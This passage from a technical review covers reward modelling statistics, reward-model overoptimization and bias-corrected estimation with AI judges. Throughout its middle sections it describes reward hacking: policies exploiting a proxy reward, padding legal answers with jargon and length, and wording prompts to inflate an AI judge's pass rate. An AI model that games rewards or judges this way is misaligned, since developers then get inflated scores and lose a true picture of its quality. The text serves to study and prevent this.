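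With 800 easy and 200 hard items, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 2,562.5, so the effective sample size is about 390. The 1,000 old labels are about as informative as 390 equally weighted ones.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, update a reward model without collecting new labels. Like debiased DPO, their method weights each old comparison by how much more likely the current policy is than the old one to write both answers. They assume people judge the same two answers the same way whichever model wrote them, so the human preference cancels out of the weight. They then retrain the reward model on the weighted comparisons and continue training the policy. On summarization and chatbot tasks, this method produced better policies than standard reinforcement learning or DPO.

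Weighting helps because a reward model can't match human preferences everywhere. Training on the old comparisons makes it most accurate on the old policy's answers, and the weights shift that accuracy towards the current policy's answers. But weighting also adds noise. The upper bound on the error from limited data is proportional to the largest weight and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight is ten times higher, keeping the same bound takes about 100 times as many comparisons.

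Developers can reduce the noise in the estimate by raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of ½, a weight of 100 becomes 10. However, the adjusted weights no longer fully correct for the shift.

### Why the weights fail for long text

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, so small differences between two models compound. If a new model gives every token of a 300-token answer a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the answer's weight (its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one) is 1.05³⁰⁰, or about 2.3 million. If every token's probability is 5% lower, the weight is about one five-millionth. A few answers can therefore outweigh thousands of others.

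Landesberg and Narayan measured the effective sample size on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The old answers came from Llama 3.3 70B. The new policies were the larger Llama 3.1 405B, the original model with a different system prompt, and a deliberately unhelpful model. The effective sample size for these three was 0.4 to 0.7% of the data, equivalent to 20 to 35 answers. Even for an identical copy of the old model, whose weights should all be 1, it was only 26%. The probabilities were unreliable, possibly because the software split the text into tokens differently when it scored an existing answer than when it generated one.

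The researchers then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size to between 82 and 95% for the three changed policies. This did not make the estimates useful. When they used the weighted old answers to decide which of two policies was better, they were right 47% of the time, about the same as guessing. Generating new answers and scoring them with a calibrated judge was right 94% of the time. (GPT-5 supplied the gold labels, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-5 and not with people.)

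A high effective sample size means only that the weights are similar. If they are all close to 1, the estimate for a new model is close to the old model's average score, whatever the new model writes. The old data covered too little of the text that the new models typically produce. The researchers defined each new model's typical text as the 90% of its answers with the highest average log-probability per token under that model. Only 19 to 49% of the old answers fell within this range, compared with 80% for the identical copy. They advise against relying on old answers when this share is below 70%.

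Weighting can't add answers that are missing from the dataset. In principle, a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the density ratio always exists, but a dataset of a million answers will almost certainly not include one that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the old model.

A reward model has the same difficulty with unfamiliar answers. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the model's error in use in terms of its error on the original data and a factor that grows as the policy moves away from those data. In the simplest such bound, the factor is one divided by the square root of the effective share of the sample. If that share is 0.7%, the average error on new answers could be up to 12 times the typical error on old ones.

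### What each remedy assumes

Reweighting assumes that the labels would still be right for the same items today. It can correct for a change in prompts or answers, but not for new annotation rules or a change in the errors a judge makes on the same kind of item. It also needs accurate density ratios and old data that include the kinds of answers the new model writes. These conditions are easier to meet for short answers or small changes to a model than for long answers from a new one.

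Developers can avoid density ratios by having the current model write new answers and labelling those. This works if the labeller is still reliable on the new answers and follows the current rules. Singh and colleagues could retrain their judges safely because maths problems have answer keys. Open-ended tasks have no answer keys, so someone has to judge the newer model's answers, which may be harder to judge than the old ones. Relabelling with an AI judge is cheap, but the judge's errors can also change with the model it is judging. After calibration on ordinary answers, the judge used by Landesberg and Narayan overrated the deliberately unhelpful model by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

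Regularization, such as anchoring or a KL penalty, keeps the trained model close to an earlier one. It assumes that the earlier model already has the features or behavior the new setting requires, and that the penalty preserves them. It needs no labels from the new setting, so developers can use it before they know what will change. But they can't tell from the old data whether it has worked. Le and colleagues chose the anchoring strength by accuracy on HelpSteer3, where the Qwen student slightly beat its teacher. They needed labels from Anthropic Helpful to find that the student had become worse on that dataset.

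## Optimizing a model against a learned reward

Training a policy also changes the answers that the reward model scores. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they are good or overrated, so the policy tends to produce more answers that the reward model scores wrongly, even if the users, prompts and labelling rules stay the same.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimization leads to kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable. For example, if the longer answers in those data were usually better, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep adding text well after it stops helping.

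Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward (the reward model's score) keeps rising while the true reward (the score a gold labeller would give) falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

### What determines the true gain

For a single prompt, write *r* for the true reward, *r̂* for the proxy reward and π₀ for the base model, the policy before training. Let λ be the weight of the KL penalty, written β in earlier sections. As in the derivation of DPO, the policy that maximizes the proxy reward minus the penalty is

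$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \pi_0(y)\,w(y), \qquad w(y) = \frac{e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{0}\big[e^{\hat r/\lambda}\big]}$$

where 𝔼₀ is an average over the base model's answers. The weight *w* is the factor by which training makes an answer more common, and its average under the base model is 1. The average true reward after training is 𝔼₀[*r w*], so the gain is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r] - \mathbb{E}_0[r] = \mathbb{E}_0[r\,w] - \mathbb{E}_0[r]\,\mathbb{E}_0[w] = \mathrm{Cov}_0(r, w)$$

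Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove this identity in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. The true reward improves if the answers that training makes more common are better than average.

When λ is large, *w* is approximately linear in the proxy reward, and the gain is roughly Cov₀(*r*, *r̂*)/λ, which is positive if the two rewards generally rise together. As λ shrinks, the weight concentrates on the few answers with the highest proxy scores, and the gain depends on how good those answers are.

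Suppose 70% of the base model's answers are mediocre, with true and proxy rewards of 0. Another 29.9% are good, with both rewards equal to 1. The remaining 0.1% are bad answers that the reward model overrates, with a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 2.

| λ | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.5% |
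| 1/2 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.8% |
| 1/3 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 5.7% |
| 1/4 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 15% |
| 1/10 | 1.99 | −0.97 | 99% |

The two rewards have a correlation of 0.98 across the base model's answers. A reward model can therefore look almost perfect on ordinary answers and still ruin a policy optimized hard against it.

When the reward model overrates an answer, the error multiplies the answer's unnormalized weight by e^(error/λ). The reward model overrates the bad answers by 3, which multiplies their weights by about 20 when λ is 1 and by about 10 trillion when λ is 1/10.

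Developers can also use the identity to compare reward models before any training, by scoring a sample of the base model's answers with both the reward model and a gold labeller. But the estimate is least reliable when λ is small. In the example, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no bad answers.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Best-of-*n* sampling optimizes against a reward model without any training. The model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

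Suppose the true reward and the reward model's error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. The proxy reward is their sum, which has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer's proxy reward is about 2.5 above average. The true reward and the error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts for half of this gain on average. The true gain is therefore about 1.25. The KL distance from the base model is at most

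$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n} = \ln 16 - \frac{15}{16} = 1.84$$

In general, the true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by the true reward's share of the proxy's variance. If the errors had four times the variance of the true reward, the proxy gain would be 3.9 and the true gain only 0.8. But in this model, selecting from more answers never reduces the true gain. With 1,000 answers and the original errors, the proxy gain is 4.6 and the true gain is 2.3.

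Best-of-*n* also gains a lot of proxy reward for the KL distance it moves. With these normally distributed scores, no policy within a KL distance of 1.84 could have a proxy gain above 2.7. On summarization and safety tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-*n* came close to the theoretical limit, while DPO, GRPO and PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT) fell well short of it. These results are for the reward being optimized, so they don't show which method produces better answers. Reaching the far end of the curve also took almost 10,000 answers per prompt.

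### Errors with heavy tails

With normal errors, the top-scoring answer is usually both fairly good and fairly overrated. If the errors instead have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a huge error falls more slowly than any exponential, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error. If errors are also unrelated to quality, an answer chosen for its error is no better than average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that under these conditions, and if the true reward has a lighter tail, the gain in true reward from picking answers above a threshold shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

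A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose the chance that a base-model answer scores above *t* is 1/*t*³. A policy could copy the base model 99% of the time and give an answer scoring at least 1,000 the other 1% of the time. Its average proxy reward would rise by about 10, at a KL distance of roughly

$$0.01 \times \ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} = 0.16$$

If 0.001% of the policy's answers instead scored a million, the proxy gain would still be about 10, but the KL distance would be only 0.0003. The true reward would barely change, because nearly all the answers would be the same as before. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, though, the KL distance would be about 5,000 for a policy that gave an answer scoring 1,000 in 1% of cases.

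The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to have light tails. On 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat, the scores of the reward model Starling 7B-alpha were roughly normal. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL distance of 13.

Light-tailed errors are not enough to make optimization safe, though. The proof that they allow large true gains also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which real errors probably aren't. In the table above, no score exceeds 2, but the policy still collapses because the errors fall on bad answers.

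### The first scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI were the first to systematically measure this effect. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one this model scored higher as preferred. They used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized policies against these proxies.

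Let *d* be the square root of the KL distance between the optimized policy and the initial one. The gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where α and β are fitted constants that differ between methods and reward models. Roughly speaking, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly errors erode it. For best-of-*n*, the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

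With larger reward models, β fell smoothly, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on fewer did little better than chance. Quadrupling the data improved results substantially, but going through the same data four times did not improve them.

The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance. The optimization method mattered a lot. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL distance than best-of-*n* to reach the same proxy reward, so a distance that is safe for one method doesn't show what distance is safe for the other.

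Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. The formula fitted well. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but did not remove the overoptimization.

Because models supplied the gold labels, a policy judged by people could start to get worse earlier than these curves suggest.

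### How much optimization a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, the true rewards of answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a share *p* of all possible answers relevant. With *M* comparisons and a KL distance of at most *K*, the true gain can't exceed

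$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The data impose a limit because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. In this model, the comparisons give no information about the quality of other answers, so a policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2*M*. The limit contains a logarithm because the average maximum of *m* normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln *m*) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that reach the limit up to a constant factor.

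The formula implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would support a KL distance larger by ln 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-*n*, this means about ten times as many candidate answers. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Returns to more data are modest. With *p* = 1, increasing the dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by 37%.

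To test the formula, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each dataset size, they measured the highest gold reward that best-of-*n* reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(ln *M*) plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, versus 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. Plain ln *M* explained 99.0%, a statistically indistinguishable result, but the predicted form fit better for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when noise changed about a third of the labels.

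These experiments test how high the peak is, but the rule for setting the KL budget comes from the theory. The researchers reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training policies, and they used no human labels.

### When only the proxy reward improves

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes/no legal questions. Their proxy reward, a hand-written formula rather than a learned model, favored citations, legal jargon and length, whether or not the answer was right. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

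Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, mostly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. The formula kept rewarding length beyond the limit of 256 tokens per response, so responses grew until they hit the limit, which cut off the final answer line. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%, but it answered only about 35 questions.

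The true reward, which was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, hid much of this collapse. When a model does little better than guessing, an attempt scores about the same on average as a missing answer. On the test questions, the average reward would have been about 0.10 before training (50% right, 40% wrong) and 0.03 afterwards.

### Why the true reward need not rise and then fall

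An imperfect reward model can produce several kinds of curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest exception to the usual curve. If the reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting by its wrong scores never does harm. The independent normal errors described above shrink the gain from selection but don't reverse it.

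The covariance identity helps explain the other cases. As λ shrinks, the true reward improves as long as it covaries positively with the proxy reward among the *current* policy's answers. In the three-answer example, this covariance is positive at first, when the main difference is between mediocre and good answers. It turns negative at a λ of about 1/3, once bad answers are common enough.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-*n* and similar methods, the average true reward has at most one turning point, so it can only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The last case could occur if a reward model overrates a common kind of mediocre answer but gives its highest scores to excellent ones.

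Wahi points out that a policy can move far from the base model in a direction where the scores are accurate, or move only a little and reach a point where they are flawed, so distance from the base model doesn't determine which case applies. In one of his examples, rewriting a prompt to use an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate for explanations of software defects from 23.1% to 80.0% without changing precision in identifying the defects.

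### Defences against overoptimization

The main defences act on different parts of the process.

| Defence | How it works | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Charges the policy for moving away from a reference model | The reward model's errors |
| Ensemble | Lowers the reward when several reward models disagree | Errors that all the models share |
| Fresh labels | Retrain the reward model on the current policy's answers | The labeller's own errors |
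| Early stopping | Ends optimization when gold labels stop improving | The limit that the reward model sets on the gain |

**KL penalties.** Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. The policy moved less far, but the penalty did not improve its gold reward at any given KL distance. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

The KL penalty is also weak against shortcuts that the base model already takes. If a shortcut appears in 5% of the base model's answers, a policy that uses it every time has a KL distance from the base model of only ln 20, or about 3.0. *ARMOR* (2026) describes policies that collapse onto such shortcuts despite a KL penalty. A very strong penalty also discourages useful changes.

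*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large-scale training runs omit the penalty. One of those runs used rule-based rewards for reasoning, so omitting the penalty may not be safe with a learned reward model. Another option is to periodically reset the reference model to the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports higher gold rewards with resets than with a fixed or gradually weakening penalty.

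*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. If the five scores for an answer are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the average is 2, so one faulty model has doubled the reward. The lowest score is 1, and the average minus half the variance is 0.

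A larger reward model again served as the gold standard. In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the noisy labels, plain averaging still led to overoptimization, but the other two methods did not. In reinforcement learning, those two methods prevented overoptimization when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, with no notable loss in performance. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

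In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles reduced overoptimization, especially when the members came from separately pretrained models, but some failures remained because every member made the same mistake. Coste and colleagues may have seen better results because they took their labels from the gold model and added only random errors, which left no systematic error for all five models to learn. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging *n* models reduces their independent errors at a rate of 1/√*n* but leaves any shared bias intact.

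**Fresh labels.** A developer can alternate between training the policy, labelling its new answers and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting a distance *d* into *k* equal rounds adds β*d* ln *k* to the gold reward, if its constants stay the same in every round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF on small models, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level at KL distances above about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest labels also beat the first round by a wide margin, so the benefit doesn't come just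 from more data.

Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice, while policies that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover.

**Early stopping.** Khalaf and colleagues use gold labels to decide how hard to optimize. Their method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and gold scores to calculate the number of candidates, or the strength of selection, at which the gold reward peaks. In a simulation where the two scores disagreed only on the top 5% of answers, well-tuned selection gave about 10% more true reward than always picking the top-scoring answer from 50 or more. In tests with trained reward models, HedgeTune found the peak when there was one. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best choice was not to optimize.

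In reinforcement learning, developers have to collect gold labels on answers from successive versions of the policy. Small declines in the acceptance rate are hard to detect. If people label 400 answers from each of two versions and accept about half, the difference between the acceptance rates has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Developers also need a separate set of gold labels for the version they choose, because the score that led them to choose it will be partly luck.

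## Estimating how a model behaves from an imperfect judge

To decide when to stop training a model or whether to release it, developers need to estimate how often its answers are acceptable. People can label a few hundred answers and an AI judge can label many thousands, but the judge makes mistakes. Several methods combine the two sets of labels into one estimate with a valid margin of error.

### Why more judged answers don't remove the bias

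The judge from the earlier examples has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If 80% of a model's answers are acceptable, the judge accepts 90% of those (72% of all answers) and 20% of the rest (4%), so it accepts 76% overall.

With 5,000 judged answers, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 74.8% to 77.2% and excludes the true value. With 50,000, it runs from 75.6% to 76.4%. The extra answers give a more precise estimate of how often the judge accepts an answer, not of how often the model is right. For this judge, the two rates are equal only when two thirds of the answers are acceptable, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections then cancel.

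*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used human votes from Chatbot Arena to test GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges of contests between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. In one of the six pairings of judge and opponent, the judge's errors happened to cancel, and intervals based on its raw verdicts nearly always contained the true win rate. In three others, the intervals never contained it.

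### Inverting the judge's error rates

Write θ for the true share of acceptable answers and *p* for the share the judge accepts. Then

$$p = \text{sensitivity}\cdot\theta + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\theta) = (1-\text{specificity}) + J\theta$$

Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + \text{specificity} - 1}{J}$$

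In the example, this gives (0.76 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 0.8, the true value. Egami and Shin apply the same rescaling to single votes.

The weakness is the division by *J*. It multiplies every error in the numerator by 1/*J*, and so the variance by 1/*J*². A one-point error becomes 1.4 points when *J* is 0.7 and 5 points when *J* is 0.2. The judge's error rates also come from a finite calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance for *n* judged answers and a calibration set with *m*₁ acceptable and *m*₀ unacceptable answers. With *q*₁ for sensitivity and *q*₀ for specificity, it is

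$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}\right]$$

Suppose people label 200 random answers, of which 160 are acceptable, and the judge labels 5,000 others. The judge-based estimate of the share of acceptable answers has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the 200 human labels alone. Having the judge label an unlimited number of answers would only lower the 3.4 to 3.3.

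If sensitivity and specificity are equal, *J* must be above about 0.71 for this method to beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The method does badly here because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It ignores the most direct evidence in them, which is that people accepted 160 of the 200 answers.

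### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the judge's acceptance rate and subtracts its average error on the calibration set:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p - \left(\hat p_{\text{cal}} - \bar y_{\text{cal}}\right)$$

The part in parentheses is the share of calibration answers that the judge accepts minus the share that people accept. Of the 200 calibration answers, the judge would typically accept 152 (144 good and 8 bad), while people accept 160. The judge's average error is therefore (152 − 160)/200, or −4 percentage points, and subtracting it from the judge's 76% gives 80%. Debiased DPO applies the same subtraction to a training loss.

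If people label a random sample of the answers being evaluated, the prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimate is right on average for any judge, even one with systematic errors. For example, a judge's preference for long answers affects its scores in the labeled sample as much, on average, as in the rest of the answers, so PPI can estimate the resulting bias from the sample and subtract it.

The variance has one part for each set of labels. With *ŷ* for the judge's label on an answer and *y* for the human one (1 for acceptable, 0 for not), it is

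$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y - y)}{m} = \frac{0.182}{5000} + \frac{0.118}{200}$$

which gives a standard error of about 0.025, or 2.5 points. The gain over human labels comes from the second term. Human labels have a variance of 0.16, but the judge's error has a variance of only 0.118, since it is zero whenever the judge is right. With a bad enough judge the error varies more than the labels do, and PPI becomes worse than ignoring the judge.

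PPI++, a tuned version, avoids this by choosing how much weight λ to give the judge:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

The first term is the share of calibration answers that people accept. The second adjusts for an unrepresentative sample. If the judge accepts 78% of the calibration answers but 76% of the others, the sample probably contains slightly too many acceptable answers, so the estimate should come down. The size of the adjustment depends on how well the judge's verdict predicts people's. Here, people accept 95% of the answers the judge accepts and 33% of those it rejects. That difference of 0.61, reduced slightly because *n* is finite, gives a λ of 0.59, so the estimate drops by 0.59 times the 2-point gap, or about 1.2 points. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI.

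With the best λ, the *m* human labels are worth

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1-\rho^2\,\frac{n}{n+m}}, \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{J^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{p(1-p)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Here ρ² is 0.43, so the 200 labels are worth 341. As the number of judged answers grows, the saving approaches a factor of 1/(1 − 0.43) = 1.75, or 351 labels, and no further judging will raise it.

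The table compares the methods for this judge and for a poor one whose sensitivity and specificity are both 60%.

| Method | Standard error, *J* = 0.7 | Equivalent human labels | Standard error, *J* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels only | 2.8 points | 200 | 2.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.4 | 141 | 17.7 |
| PPI | 2.5 | 255 | 4.2 |
| PPI++ | 2.2 | 341 | 2.8 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI. With yes/no labels, PPI++ is also as precise in large samples as any method can be without further assumptions.

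The Chatbot Arena test used 41 to 49 human labels for each pair of models. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which gives almost no information, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI, and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++. But the human labels alone would have given a width of about 0.25 by the standard formula, so the judges seem to have added nothing. The judges' estimated *J* was only 0.14 to 0.46.

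A rule of thumb in Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) would have predicted this. In his simulations, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 multiplied the value of the human labels by 1.57 on average, while a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 was not worth using. The Arena judges had a ρ² of roughly 0.02 to 0.22.

### What each correction assumes

Rogan–Gladen's one advantage is that it still works when the calibration set has a different share of acceptable answers, as in Landesberg and Narayan's test. Suppose people labelled a calibration set from an older model, and only half of those answers were acceptable. The judge's average error on that set is +5 points, so PPI would estimate 76 − 5 = 71%, and PPI++ about 64%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 80%, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

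| Method | What must match between the calibration set and the judged answers |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | The share of acceptable answers |
| Rogan–Gladen | The judge's sensitivity and specificity |
| PPI | The judge's average error |
| PPI++ | The share of acceptable answers and the judge's acceptance rate |

PPI++ is the natural choice when developers can collect a fresh random sample of the answers under evaluation, because such a sample meets every condition in the table. Rogan–Gladen is for calibration sets that are older or were built to contain many bad answers. It fails if the judge's error rates differ between the calibration set and the answers under evaluation, and dividing by *J* magnifies the resulting error. Developers run this risk when they share one calibration set across several models.

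### How much knowing the judge's error rates would help

In the example, most of the remaining uncertainty is about the judge. If developers knew its sensitivity and specificity exactly, the 200 human labels and 5,000 judged answers together would be as informative as about 2,350 human labels, instead of 341. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) give the formula behind this result in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, where they try to capture part of the gain by bounding the judge's error rates.

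The method searches for the failure rate and judge error rates that best explain all the labels, keeping the error rates within a plausible range. That range could come from outside knowledge of the judge, but in the experiments it came from the same human labels. For example, if the judge wrongly accepted 8 of 40 bad answers, the method would limit that error rate to between about 14 and 29%.

On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, which is like having 10% more human labels. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

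Wrong bounds introduce a bias that more data won't remove. If developers fixed the example judge's sensitivity at 93% instead of 90%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be 76.7% no matter how many answers the judge labelled. Ranges taken from the data are safer than fixed values, though Shen and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover using the same labels twice.

### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

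*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, with yes/no labels and random sampling, no unbiased method has lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight, so any such correction can reduce the number of gold labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). Its main theorem is that if the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, then ρ² is at most ½, and the judge can at best halve the number of gold labels needed.

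The judge's mistakes are its false alarms plus the failures it misses. The model's failures are the ones the judge catches plus the ones it misses. Missed failures count toward both totals, so if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model has failures, it must raise at least as many false alarms as it catches failures. At most half of its flags are then real. If the judge does better than chance, ρ² is at most the share of flags that are real times the share of failures caught, so ρ² is also at most ½.

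High agreement between the judge and people is no protection, because the theorem holds at any level of agreement. If nearly all answers are acceptable, even a useless judge that accepts nearly everything will agree with people most of the time.

A given judge also becomes less useful as models improve. The table shows this for the example judge, with sensitivity fixed at 90% and specificity at 80%.

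| Acceptable answers | Judge's agreement with people | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 1.75 times |
| 90% | 89% | 1.45 times |
| 95% | 89.5% | 1.25 times |
| 99% | 89.9% | 1.05 times |

In the first row, the judge is more accurate than the model, so the theorem doesn't apply, but the saving is still below 2.

Measured savings were also mostly below the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, many were far below a factor of 2. They reached 2 or more only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chat answers on MT-Bench, some savings came close to 2 but none reached it. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the saving rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B but stayed below 2 for stronger models.

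The models in these tests are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the particular models. Its limit applies unless judging is easier than doing the task. Dorner and colleagues also prove, for PPI, that a judge with half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of 4. A judge might achieve that if it can see a reference answer or run the code. The theorem's limit also assumes that people label a random sample, and choosing which answers to label more carefully can slightly exceed it.

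### When failures are rare

Safety evaluations often look for rare failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that wide use can make low-probability events certain to happen eventually. At ten million conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day.

Suppose a judge flags 90% of failures and passes 99% of harmless conversations. (Here a positive is a failure, so these are its sensitivity and specificity.) With a true failure rate of 0.1%, it would label 100,000 conversations as follows:

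| | Failures | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

The judge flags 1.09% of conversations, about eleven times the true failure rate, and only 8% of its flags are correct. It would flag 1.00% of conversations from a model that never failed. If developers cut the model's true failure rate tenfold, the flag rate would drop only from 1.09% to 1.01%.

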